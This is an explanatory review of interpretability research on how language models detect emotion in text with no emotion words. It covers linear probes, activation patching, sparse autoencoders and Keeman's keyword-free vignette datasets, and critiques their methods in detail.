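# How language models detect emotion in text that contains no emotion words

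## Background: two questions about emotion in text, and how to look for the answers inside a model

Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A lot of that text is about people's feelings, and a good part of it conveys a feeling without naming it. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen table set for two, where one plate is untouched and the coffee is cold. A man's photo and a small urn are opposite the woman's seat.

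Most people will read this passage as grief. Software that scores sentiment from lists of words detects almost no emotion in it, because the passage has no emotion words and the only word with a pleasant or unpleasant connotation is "cold", which describes the coffee.

Understanding the emotion in a passage that contains no emotion words involves two tasks. Salience detection is recognising that the text is emotionally significant, whatever the emotion. Emotion categorisation is working out which named emotion it conveys. It's possible to do the first without the second. For example, a person who hears raised voices through a wall may be sure that something is the matter but have no idea whether the neighbours are angry or frightened. Researchers look at what a language model computes while it processes a text to try to find out whether it does these tasks in two separate steps, and whether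 it needs emotion words for either.

### Why emotion words get in the way

Suppose a researcher feeds a model "I am furious" and some neutral sentences, and finds a reliable difference in the model's internal activity. The difference might track anger or just the word "furious", and the researcher can't tell which, because both explanations predict the same result on every sentence tested. In *AIPsy-Affect*, a paper that presents a set of test texts, Keeman (2026) makes this the central complaint about earlier work. The same ambiguity affects anything built on the finding. If a researcher pushes a model's activity in the "desperate" direction and its behaviour changes, the cause could be a representation of desperation or just of the vocabulary associated with that word.

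An emotion keyword is a word that names an emotion, or a close synonym, such as "furious" or "grief". Keyword-free text conveys an emotion through situation and behaviour alone. Testing models on keyword-free text avoids the confound and shows how well they detect emotion without keywords.

Keeman writes that every existing study of emotion inside language models used texts with explicit emotion vocabulary, but "most" would be safer. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories*, built one of the corpora used in these studies, crowd-enVENT, by asking people to complete sentences such as "I felt anger when/because…". They chose this format partly so that writers would have less need to name the emotion, and they masked the remaining emotion names before showing the texts to other readers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference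 in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used the corpus to study model internals and quotes one entry that has no emotion keyword, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", which is labeled "pride".

The worry is not new. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) examined texts that describe an event without naming the emotion, and suggested that nearly all emotion classifiers of the time had learned word associations and could not interpret events. According to Keeman, no one had yet done a controlled comparison of keyword-rich and keyword-free texts inside the same models.

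### What there is to measure inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each vector has 2,048 numbers.

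The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. If "baseball" appeared earlier, attention can shift the vector for "bat" towards sport and away from the animal. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately. Both of them add their output to the vector that was already there, so that for any one position

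h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention added in that layer and m(l) is what the feed-forward sublayer added. This running sum is the residual stream. "Activations" is the general name for all these intermediate numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A researcher who wants a model to name an emotion can therefore end the prompt with "Answer:" and see which emotion word is most probable. This is also why studies of emotion tend to measure at the final position. The urn and the untouched plate appear many tokens earlier, so what the model extracts from them can influence the answer only if attention carries it forward to that position.

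Models differ in how many layers they have, so comparisons between them use normalised depth, the layer's number divided by the model's total. Layer 4 has a normalised depth of 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, but about 0.1 in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

A base model has only been through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions. If the base model already has an ability, the later training did not create it.

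### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is the linear probe. The researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and fits a small classifier whose score is a weighted sum of those activations, w·x + b. The researcher then tests the classifier on texts it has not seen. The model itself does not change. Keller and Eisenmann point out that neuroscientists do essentially the same thing when they decode brain scans, except that a scan blurs together hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a model's activations can be recorded exactly.

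A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three emotional texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two neutral texts score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one emotional and one neutral text. The emotional text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1.0 means that every emotional text scored higher than every neutral one, by any margin. With eight emotions, one can compute an AUROC for each emotion against the other seven and take the average. Guessing still gives 0.5, but a guess among eight emotion names would be right only 12.5% of the time, so AUROC shouldn't be read as accuracy.

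A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, describes how the boom in probing between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and warns that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from it. Poor performance by a linear probe also does not show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones did.

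To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something and see how the output responds. In activation patching, they run the model on a source text, such as one about rage, and save the activations at a chosen layer and position. They then run it on a target text about grief, replace the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and run the remaining layers. If the answer changes from grief to rage, the copied activations contained information that the later layers use. Identifying that information can take more experiments. The choice of layer also matters, because patching the whole residual stream at the final position just before the output transfers the answer almost automatically, since the vector already encodes the answer by then.

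In ablation, or knockout, the researcher removes a layer's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size, then measures how much worse the model does at the task. A large drop in performance shows that the model needed that output for something, though not necessarily for detecting emotion. Disabling a layer might leave the model unable to follow the prompt at all, so a good ablation study also tests an unrelated task, such as naming fruit, for comparison.

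Tests for presence and tests for use have given different results in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count easily from the same positions, but altering the activations there had almost no effect. These were vision models with a narrow task, so the result doesn't show anything about emotion itself, but it is a reason not to assume that a model uses information in the layer where a probe reads it best.

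The last tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), helps with the problem that single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent an activation vector using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given text, and to rebuild the original vector from those few. Many of the features are interpretable. For instance, one might be active on passages about loss. An SAE alone shows which features are active but, like a probe, doesn't show whether what it finds matters. A researcher can test that by ablating a single feature, which is far more precise than disabling a layer.

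*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that probes detect. It used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split activations into features, then separated the features that both the probe and the model's output depended on from those that only the probe relied on. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features. A good part of what a probe picks up can therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

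### One process or two

According to the two-stage account, salience detection and emotion categorisation are separable computations. Salience detection happens first, in the early layers, and works equally well with or without emotion keywords. Emotion categorisation happens later and works somewhat better with keywords.

This account comes mainly from *Whether, Not Which*, a March 2026 preprint by Keeman, its sole author, who also wrote all the keyword-free texts. Keeman tested six models of between one and nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The paper calls salience detection "affect reception", a name that comes from neuroscience. One well-known theory in that field holds that a fast, crude pathway in the brain flags a stimulus as emotionally important before a slower one identifies the emotion. Keeman offers this as an analogy and does not claim that transformer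 layers correspond to parts of the brain.

The argument for two separate computations also uses logic from neuropsychology. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, examined a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient learned which sights and sounds accompanied a stimulus that provokes a bodily reaction, but never developed a bodily reaction to those sights and sounds. This is a single dissociation, in which damage harms one ability and spares another. A patient with damage to the hippocampus developed the bodily reaction but did not learn the facts. Together the two cases form a double dissociation.

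Together, the two patients show that a single capacity for learning cannot explain both results. It could explain the first patient alone, if facts are easier to learn and the damage left just enough capacity to learn them. But the second patient is better than the first at bodily learning and worse at factual learning, and a change in one capacity that improves both could not produce that difference. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove the general case in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, showing that if one measure rises while another falls, the two cannot both be increasing functions of the same single source.

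In Keeman's central comparison, removing the keywords makes it harder to read off which emotion a text conveys but leaves the detection of emotion intact. This single dissociation fits the two-stage account, but it also fits a simpler one. A model might extract a single graded quantity, emotional information, and need, say, 3 units of it to detect emotion and 8 to name the emotion. If a text with keywords yields 10 units and a text without them yields 6, detection is perfect on both but naming suffers on the text without keywords, even though there is no second process. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, a paper about experiments that disturb parts of the brain with magnetic pulses, explains that a single dissociation can arise merely because one task is less sensitive than the other. That could be the case here, since telling emotional texts from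 neutral ones is surely easier than picking one emotion out of eight.

In a model, a double dissociation would mean that disabling one set of features ruins detection but spares naming, and disabling another set does the reverse. That would rule out the idea that both abilities depend on a single graded quantity. It would not prove that the model contains two self-contained modules, because, as *Systemic neuropsychology* notes, double dissociations can also emerge in artificial neural networks whose processing is spread across the whole system. In a strict version of the two-stage account, naming takes the output of detection as its input, so anything that ruins detection should ruin naming too. A double dissociation should then be impossible, and finding one would suggest that naming has a route that does not pass through detection.

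## Writing texts that convey an emotion without naming it

Researchers can make keyword-free texts by taking existing texts and removing the emotion words, or by writing new texts that never had any.

### Removing the words from tweets

*IEST* (Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues, 2018) removed emotion words from tweets. The title stands for Implicit Emotion Shared Task, a competition in which 30 teams built programs to guess the emotion that the missing word expressed. The organisers collected tweets in which a word such as "furious" or "sad" came just before "that", "because" or "when", since the rest of such a tweet probably describes the cause of the emotion. They replaced the emotion word with a placeholder, and the programs had to choose among six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. One tweet describes how it is "when you feel like you are invisible to others",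 which suggests sadness.

The remaining words often still indicated the emotion. The organisers built a baseline program that registered only which words and two-word sequences a tweet contained. After training on about 153,000 tweets, it reached an F1 score of 60% (F1 combines how often the program's answers are right with how many of the cases it finds). Random guessing would score about 17%. The best entry reached 71%, while people recruited online scored 45% on a sample of 900 tweets. In the tweets that every program got right, Klinger and colleagues noticed words like "hungry" for anger and "underwear" for disgust. Some tweets also still contained other emotion words.

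A program that only registers words can learn that certain words tend to go with joy, and that was enough to beat the human readers. It can't work out why a stepmother might be pleased that the boys stayed at home, as in another of the tweets. So removing the emotion words from a text doesn't force a program to interpret the situation.

### Set A and Set B

Keeman wrote new texts for the March 2026 study and compared them with keyword-rich ones. The emotions come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who arranged eight primary emotions on a wheel, each at several intensities. Keeman used the most intense forms: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, ecstasy, admiration (intense trust) and vigilance (intense anticipation).

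Set A, the keyword-rich set, has 80 texts from the crowdsourced corpus crowd-enVENT, ten for each emotion. Crowd-enVENT has no category for anticipation, which is on Plutchik's list, so the ten vigilance texts must originally have had another label.

Set B has 96 vignettes, which are short scenes like the one with the urn. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them under rules that banned emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of a character's internal state. Keeman then searched the vignettes for 20 to 25 keywords for each of six emotions and for about 70 pleasant or unpleasant words. The "overwhelming majority" contained no emotion keyword, which implies that a few did.

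Set B's 96 vignettes cover eight emotions, each in three topics, with four vignettes for every combination. Without crossing emotion with topic, a probe could learn the topic instead of the emotion. If every grief vignette were about a death, a probe that recognised deaths would look exactly like one that recognised grief. In Set B, some grief vignettes are about a death, and others are about a ruined career or the end of a relationship. This separates emotion from topic only if other emotions share those topics, for example if some rage vignettes are also about a death. Keeman's description implies that they do, but the March paper lists the three topics only for grief.

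Set B also has 96 neutral controls, which are texts on the same topics with no emotional content. Researchers can therefore test emotion detection using Set B alone, by comparing the vignettes with their controls.

Comparing Set A with Set B is more problematic because they differ in more than keywords. Entries in crowd-enVENT are in the first person and average about 20 words, while the vignettes are in the third person, average 116 words and all come from one writer. If a model names emotions less accurately on Set B, the cause might be the missing keywords, the length, the viewpoint or the style. A cleaner test would compare each vignette with a copy that includes an added sentence naming the emotion.

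### AIPsy-Affect and the college fund

In April 2026 Keeman released a larger set, AIPsy-Affect, which includes the Set B vignettes. It has 480 texts in four parts:

| Part | Texts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 192 | keyword-free vignettes at peak intensity: 8 emotions × 6 domains × 4 |
| Neutral | 192 | one matched control for each clinical vignette |
| Moderate | 48 | milder vignettes, in three of the six domains |
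| Complex neutral | 48 | vivid scenes with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass |

Researchers use the complex neutral texts to check whether a probe responds to vivid writing rather than emotion. The March study had 24 texts for this check. Researchers use the moderate vignettes to test whether a model's response grows with the intensity of the emotion.

The six domains are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance, and witnessing something in public. Here Keeman states explicitly that all eight emotions appear in every domain. For example, financial betrayal can produce rage at a thief, grief over a lost inheritance, or terror about a child's future, and reversing the outcome produces the positive emotions. Keeman calls the new set of 192 vignettes a fourfold expansion, but it is only twice the size of the earlier set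 of 96 and still has four vignettes for each combination of emotion and domain. According to an estimate in the March paper, its tests of how the activations cluster would need about three times as many vignettes.

The vocabulary rules are also more detailed. A rage vignette may not contain synonyms such as "furious", "livid" or "seething", related forms like "fury", or phrases like "lost his temper".

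The pair that Keeman prints in full best shows how the matching works. In the rage version, a man has thrown papers across the floor. They show that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawal form. The brother made six withdrawals over nine months, each just too small to trigger a report, the last in the same week that he sat at the man's table and advised him to save more for the girl. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

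In the neutral version, the man has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown four per cent over the quarter. His brother co-signed the account when it opened. It has received six automatic deposits over nine months, the latest in a week when the brothers met for dinner. The man picks up his phone to check the account online, then puts the phone aside and updates a spreadsheet.

The neutral version keeps the people, the phone, the fund statement, the six transactions and the nine months, but removes the betrayal. The two versions are nearly the same length, at 82 and 81 words. Keido Labs, Keeman's research lab, asks that controls match the surface structure of the emotional text, and this pair mostly does, except in the endings. The rage version ends with three five-word sentences, and the neutral version with one 24-word sentence. Novelists often write short sentences at tense moments,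 so a model trained on a lot of fiction could plausibly tell the two versions apart by sentence length alone.

### Checking the vignettes with word lists and a classifier

Keeman tested three existing tools on AIPsy-Affect. VADER scores how positive or negative a text is, mainly by adding up scores for individual words. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 English words to Plutchik's eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The third tool is a small transformer trained to classify emotions, which Keeman calls the GoEmotions classifier after a collection of labelled Reddit comments. For comparison, Keeman also ran the tools on 90 keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT, ten per emotion plus ten neutral ones.

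Keeman reports a U statistic for each comparison. Dividing U by the number of pairs of texts gives the AUROC. The 192 vignettes and 192 controls form 36,864 pairs, and VADER gives the vignette the more negative score in 69% of them. The table shows how well each tool separates various texts from the neutral controls.

| Tool and score | Texts compared with the neutral controls | p | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
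| VADER, negativity | keyword-free vignettes | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.69 |
| VADER, negativity | complex neutral texts | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.68 |
| VADER, negativity | keyword-rich texts | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.63 |
| NRC, share of negative words | keyword-free vignettes | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.61 |
| Classifier, P(emotional) | keyword-free vignettes | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.73 |

VADER recognised 441 strongly positive or negative words in the vignettes, but Keeman checked them and found that none names an emotion. The most common were "hand" and "block", and "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. VADER's scores also have the wrong sign for most of the emotions. The median is −0.45 for amazement, which Keeman counts as a positive emotion, and slightly above zero for rage and grief. If emotion keywords had leaked into the vignettes, the rage and grief vignettes should have scored negative.

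This is a good argument that there are no hidden keywords, but a weaker one that vocabulary doesn't matter, because a program can detect that a text is emotional without identifying whether the emotion is pleasant. Words that suggest something unusual has happened would be enough. Keeman concludes that methods based on emotion keywords cannot recover the emotion in these vignettes, but VADER separates them from their controls almost as well as the transformer does. VADER probably isn't responding to emotion as such, since it separates the complex neutral texts, which contain words like "error", from the controls just as well.

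About 6.0% of the words in the vignettes have an emotional association in the NRC lexicon, compared with 7.1% in the controls. Negative words are slightly more common in the vignettes, by four words in a thousand. However, Keeman used an NRC-based word list and VADER while writing the vignettes and rewrote whatever they flagged, so these two checks partly test the editing.

The classifier is a more independent check because it played no part in writing the texts. It gives the vignettes an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, compared with 0.287 for the moderate vignettes and 0.236 for the controls. But its top answer is the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of the keyword-rich texts. Keeman sees this as the same pattern as in the language models, with the classifier detecting that an emotion is present but not which one.

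### Why 5.2% is weak evidence

The classifier chooses among seven labels, so random guessing would be right for about 27 of the 192 vignettes (14.3%). The classifier was right for ten. A score that far below chance is a sign that it systematically favours labels that are rarely correct, and is little evidence of how much information the texts contain.

Keeman reports that the probability collapses onto disgust for most of the emotions. That can't be the full explanation, because a classifier that always answered "disgust" would be right about all 24 loathing vignettes and score 12.5%. "Neutral", one of the seven labels, probably explains much of the rest. If P(emotional) is the total probability of the other six, then "neutral" gets 0.561 on average. It would then often be the top answer, which is always wrong for these vignettes.

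The labels don't match the vignettes very well either. *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, Hartmann's description of the classifier, lists seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. None of them fits admiration or vigilance. Keeman must have accepted some other label for these two, since the score on the keyword-rich texts could not otherwise have exceeded 75%, but doesn't say which.

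The type of text is another problem. Hartmann trained the classifier on GoEmotions and five other datasets, which together contain tweets, Reddit comments, television dialogue and students' reports of emotional events. The students' reports resemble crowd-enVENT entries, but none of the training text closely resembles a third-person literary scene. The classifier is right only 66% of the time even on held-out examples from its own datasets. Some of the fall from 82.5% to 5.2% could therefore come from the unfamiliar kind of writing rather than the lack of keywords.

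Finally, counting only top answers discards information. Suppose the classifier gave every grief vignette a slightly higher sadness score than it gave the other vignettes, but always scored disgust highest. It would never label grief correctly, yet comparing the sadness scores would pick out the grief vignettes. Linear probes use this kind of difference, and they recover the emotion in Set B well from the activations of all six language models in the March study.

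### No keywords, but plenty of hints

The two sets nearly guarantee that a model has no emotion keywords to rely on. They still contain telling vocabulary, meaning ordinary words for things and events that tend to go with an emotion, such as "urn", "died" or "withdrawal". No writer could remove all of it, since a scene about a death has to indicate that someone has died.

It matters how much a model can infer from such words without combining them. Withdrawing money from a college fund is normal when the daughter starts college. It becomes a betrayal here because the brother kept each withdrawal below the reporting threshold and told the father to save more. A model could tell the two versions apart by working this out, but it could also do so just by having learned that "withdrawal" and "thrown" are more ominous than "deposits" and "sorted".

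One way to measure the difference would be to train a word-counting program on some of the vignettes, as the organisers of the tweet competition did with their tweets, and test it on the rest. A linear probe learns from the vignettes which differences are useful, but none of Keeman's three checks does. VADER and the NRC lexicon use fixed word lists, and the classifier was trained beforehand. It's hard to guess how well the word-counting program would do. It would have only a few hundred texts to learn from, but a single author writing about six domains may well repeat the same telling words.

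### One author and no panel of readers

The vignettes are all in English and in the third person. Most depict emotions at peak intensity, so they provide little evidence about mild or mixed feelings. Keeman warns that loathing has the highest risk of leakage, because dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", may occur alongside disgust in models' training text. Keeman also warns that scenes of admiration or amazement may simply be more interesting than their controls.

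A bigger limitation is that no panel of readers rated the vignettes, so each label records only the emotion Keeman meant to convey. In the March paper, Keeman cites emotion vignettes by other psychologists for which readers picked the intended emotion more than 80% of the time, but has no such figure for Set B. The paper defends the set partly on the grounds that the models detect emotion in it almost perfectly, which is circular if the set is supposed to test whether models can do so.

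The missing ratings matter most when the task is to name the emotion. A father who discovers that his brother has emptied the college fund might well feel rage, grief, or terror about his daughter's future. The word "furious" would settle the question, but a vignette without emotion words may leave it open. If a model names the "wrong" emotion for such a vignette, it may have misunderstood the scene, or it may have given an answer that many human readers would also give.

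## Detecting that a text is emotional: the binary probe experiment

The missing reader ratings matter much less when the task is only to tell emotional texts from neutral ones, because hardly anyone would say that the father with the empty college fund feels nothing. Keeman's strongest reported results are on this task, where linear probes separated the Set B vignettes from their neutral controls almost perfectly in all six models.

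### The prompt and the probes

Keeman used a prompt format from Tak and colleagues that includes solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. Their standard prompt asks which emotions can be inferred from some short contexts, then gives two examples: "My first child was born", with the answer "joy", and "My dog died last week", with the answer "sadness". It ends with the text of interest, followed by "Answer:". Keeman doesn't print the two examples used in the March study, but the answers were also "joy" and "sadness".

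Keeman saved the activations at this colon, the final token, and trained a separate probe at each layer to tell the 96 vignettes from the 96 controls.

The prompt asks for an emotion before the model reaches the text, so the experiment can't show whether a model would register the emotion while doing something else, such as correcting the spelling. Keeman repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B instruct without the two examples (a zero-shot prompt). The AUROC for detection was still 1.000, and the AUROC for telling the eight emotions apart was 0.938, compared with 0.934 with the examples. The examples therefore aren't necessary, but they were the same in every prompt and couldn't have separated the texts by themselves. Removing them presumably left the question about emotions in place. A stricter control would ask the model something unrelated, such as how many people are in the scene.

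### A perfect score by the sixth layer

The table shows the highest AUROC in each model and the layer at which the probes first reached their ceiling.

| Model | Layers | AUROC | Ceiling reached at layer | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 16 | 1.000 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 16 | 1.000 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 32 | 1.000 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 32 | 1.000 | 3 | 0.09 |
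| Gemma-2-9B base | 42 | 1.000 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 42 | 0.999 | 4 | 0.10 |

The probes do as well on the base models as on the instruct models, so whatever they pick up comes from pre-training. They always reach their ceiling between the third and sixth layers. The normalised depths range from 9% to 38%, mostly because the models have different numbers of layers.

After four layers, a model has had only four rounds of attention to gather information from the text and bring it to the colon. That is plenty for collecting which words occurred, but it seems little for working out that a brother's six withdrawals amount to theft. Nobody knows exactly how much a model can do in four layers, though.

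### Vivid texts without emotion

Keeman acknowledges that the vignettes are richer than their controls, so a probe might separate them just by recognising detailed, sensory writing. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid but unemotional texts on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. They average 105 words, compared with 116 for the vignettes. Keeman trained a probe on all of Set B, using Llama-3.2-1B instruct, and scored the new texts with that probe without further training.

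At layer 10, the probe gave the vivid texts an average 0.04 probability of being emotional and classified none of them as emotional. The highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. Texts about nature averaged 0.11, compared with 0.003 for texts about routine processes.

Keeman compares the 0.04 with an average of 0.999 for the emotional vignettes and calls this a 25-fold margin. The comparison is flattering, because the probe had been trained on those same vignettes and had never seen the vivid texts. The lack of false alarms is more informative, but 24 texts is not many. If the true false-alarm rate on texts like these is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 24 texts is (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5% when

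p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

so a false-alarm rate of up to about 12% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The larger AIPsy-Affect set has 48 vivid texts, and a probe that passed all of them would bring the limit down to about 6%.

The scores at earlier layers are less reassuring. At layer 0, the vivid texts averaged 0.32, and some scored above 0.5. The average was below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. Keeman attributes this drop to the model's own computation. On this interpretation, the probe at layer 0 can use only the words, some of which also occur in emotional texts, and later layers resolve the ambiguity.

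That seems plausible, but it weakens the claim that detection is complete in the early layers. The probes already scored perfectly on Set B at layer 4 of this model. If the average for the vivid texts fell steadily, it was still between 0.17 and 0.32 there. A probe can therefore separate Set B perfectly while still partly confusing vivid writing, or certain words, with emotion. The vivid texts support detection at layer 10, which is 63% of the way through the model. Tak and colleagues found that, in the same model, probes that identify which emotion a text conveys also stop improving at about layer 10. If layer 10 is the better estimate for detection, then detection may not come noticeably earlier than naming the emotion.

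The layer 0 scores are also odd. Keeman describes layer 0 as the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The colon has the same embedding in every prompt, so a probe that reads it would give every text the same score. Keeman doesn't explain why the scores vary, but "layer 0" may instead be the output of the first layer, after attention has collected some information about the words.

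### What held-out texts can and can't rule out

An activation vector has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. With so many dimensions and only 192 texts, a linear probe can essentially always separate the texts it is trained on. Requiring the score w·x + b to be +1 for every vignette and −1 for every control gives 192 equations, one for each text. Even for the smallest model, the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers (2,048 weights and b) to solve them. A solution exists unless some of the activation vectors are exact combinations of others, and this would be true even if the texts had been labelled at random. Similarly, a straight line can separate three points on paper into any two groups, as long as the points aren't in a line.

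A perfect score on the training texts is therefore not evidence of a real difference, so the probes have to be judged on held-out texts. For the probes that name emotions, Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the texts, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth has been the test set. Keeman seems to have tested the binary probes the same way. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the held-out AUROC would be around 0.5. A held-out AUROC of 1.000 shows that the vignettes and controls differ consistently in a way that is visible in the activations.

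Whether that difference is emotion depends partly on how closely the held-out texts resemble the training texts. Keeman kept the classes in proportion across the five parts but doesn't mention keeping related texts together. Each vignette shares its emotion and topic with three others. If the division was otherwise random, more than 99% of the held-out vignettes had at least one of those three in the training set. A probe could then learn the phrases Keeman tends to use for, say, a ruined career, and use them to classify the held-out texts.

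Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets probably did less harm. A held-out control has the same people and objects as its vignette, which may be in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that relied on these shared details would tend to misclassify the control.

A harder test would hold out a whole topic at a time, and a better one still would use emotional and neutral texts by other writers. Keeman reports neither for the binary probe. The 24 vivid texts partly address this, but they come from the same writer, and because they are all neutral, they can only reveal false alarms, not missed emotions.

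### How much could the words do alone?

The most useful missing comparison is still a bag-of-words classifier (a program that classifies texts by counting their words) trained on the same texts. A common version uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that appear in few of the texts.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats classifiers that see the text alone. In other papers, the results of this comparison vary a lot by task. For positive and negative sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a text-only TF-IDF classifier and 0.97 for activations, and attributes the gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*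 (2026) found that TF-IDF did better than activations at predicting the strength of the evidence behind clinical claims, and that adding activations to TF-IDF helped in none of 22 models.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) provide the closest comparison for emotion in *From Encoding to Generation*. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B instruct to choose among ten emotions for 4,000 short descriptions of situations. The best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF, 54.5% for a probe on the averaged token embeddings, and 10% for guessing. Most of the best probe's accuracy could therefore be achieved from the words alone. These results don't carry over to Set B, because the descriptions often contain emotion words ("I was scared") and choosing among ten emotions is a different task from detecting whether a text is emotional. The embedding baseline would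 be especially useful for Set B, which has only 192 texts to learn from, because unlike TF-IDF it can use the similarity between the embeddings of related words such as "urn" and "coffin".

If a word classifier scored 0.70 on Set B, the probes' perfect score would be good evidence that the models combine words into meaning that the individual words don't carry. If it scored 0.98, individual words could explain almost all of the probes' performance. The controls reuse many of the vignettes' words, which should make the classifier's task harder, but they replace the words that signal trouble, which could make it easier.

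### Control tasks and the early layers

Control tasks are another way to put a probe's score in context. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so any success on this control task comes from the probe memorising which word has which label.

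A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference of 26 percentage points, which is called the probe's selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues still recommend comparing against random labels for the same reason.

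Hewitt and Liang also found that the layer with the most accurate probes may not have the most selective ones. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe can also identify tokens very accurately from the earliest layers of recent language models. That study read each token at its own position, not at a later colon, but its result still gives reason to suspect early-layer probes in particular of relying on words.

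A useful control for Set B would be to train a probe on a property of the text that is irrelevant to emotion, such as whether the scene mentions a phone. If that probe also scored 1.000 at layer 4, a perfect score for emotion at the same layer would be unremarkable. Keeman reports no control of this kind. Shuffling the labels of whole texts would be a weaker control. No text appears twice, so memorising labels would not help the probe, and it would score at chance, as a probe did when Bollepally and colleagues tried this (10.6%).

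Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used eight models to study jealousy of a more successful person and two of its causes: how superior the other person is, and how much the narrator cares about the activity. For each concept, they had Gemini-3-Pro write 200 pairs of short scenes that differ in that concept but share the same setting and sentence structure. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. They used the day of the week as an irrelevant control. They kept both scenes of each pair together in either the training set or the test set.

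The accuracy of Shou and Guan's probes fluctuated widely in the early layers and settled near 100% only in the middle and later layers. For some concepts, accuracy also peaked in early layers, but the probes from those layers did poorly when applied to later ones. Shou and Guan therefore suspected that the early success came from surface cues such as sentence length.

They didn't confirm this. Models can change how they encode something from one layer to the next, and a probe trained on the old encoding would fail even if the information were still there. However, their scenes are more tightly matched than Keeman's, and early probes were much less reliable on them. This fits the idea that loosely matched texts make early detection look better than it is, although judging how superior a rival is may simply be harder than noticing emotion. Keeman has the probes for every layer, so checking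 would take little work. One could apply the layer 4 probe to the activations at layer 10, and test whether sentence lengths alone separate the vignettes from the controls.

### Emotion, or danger and conflict?

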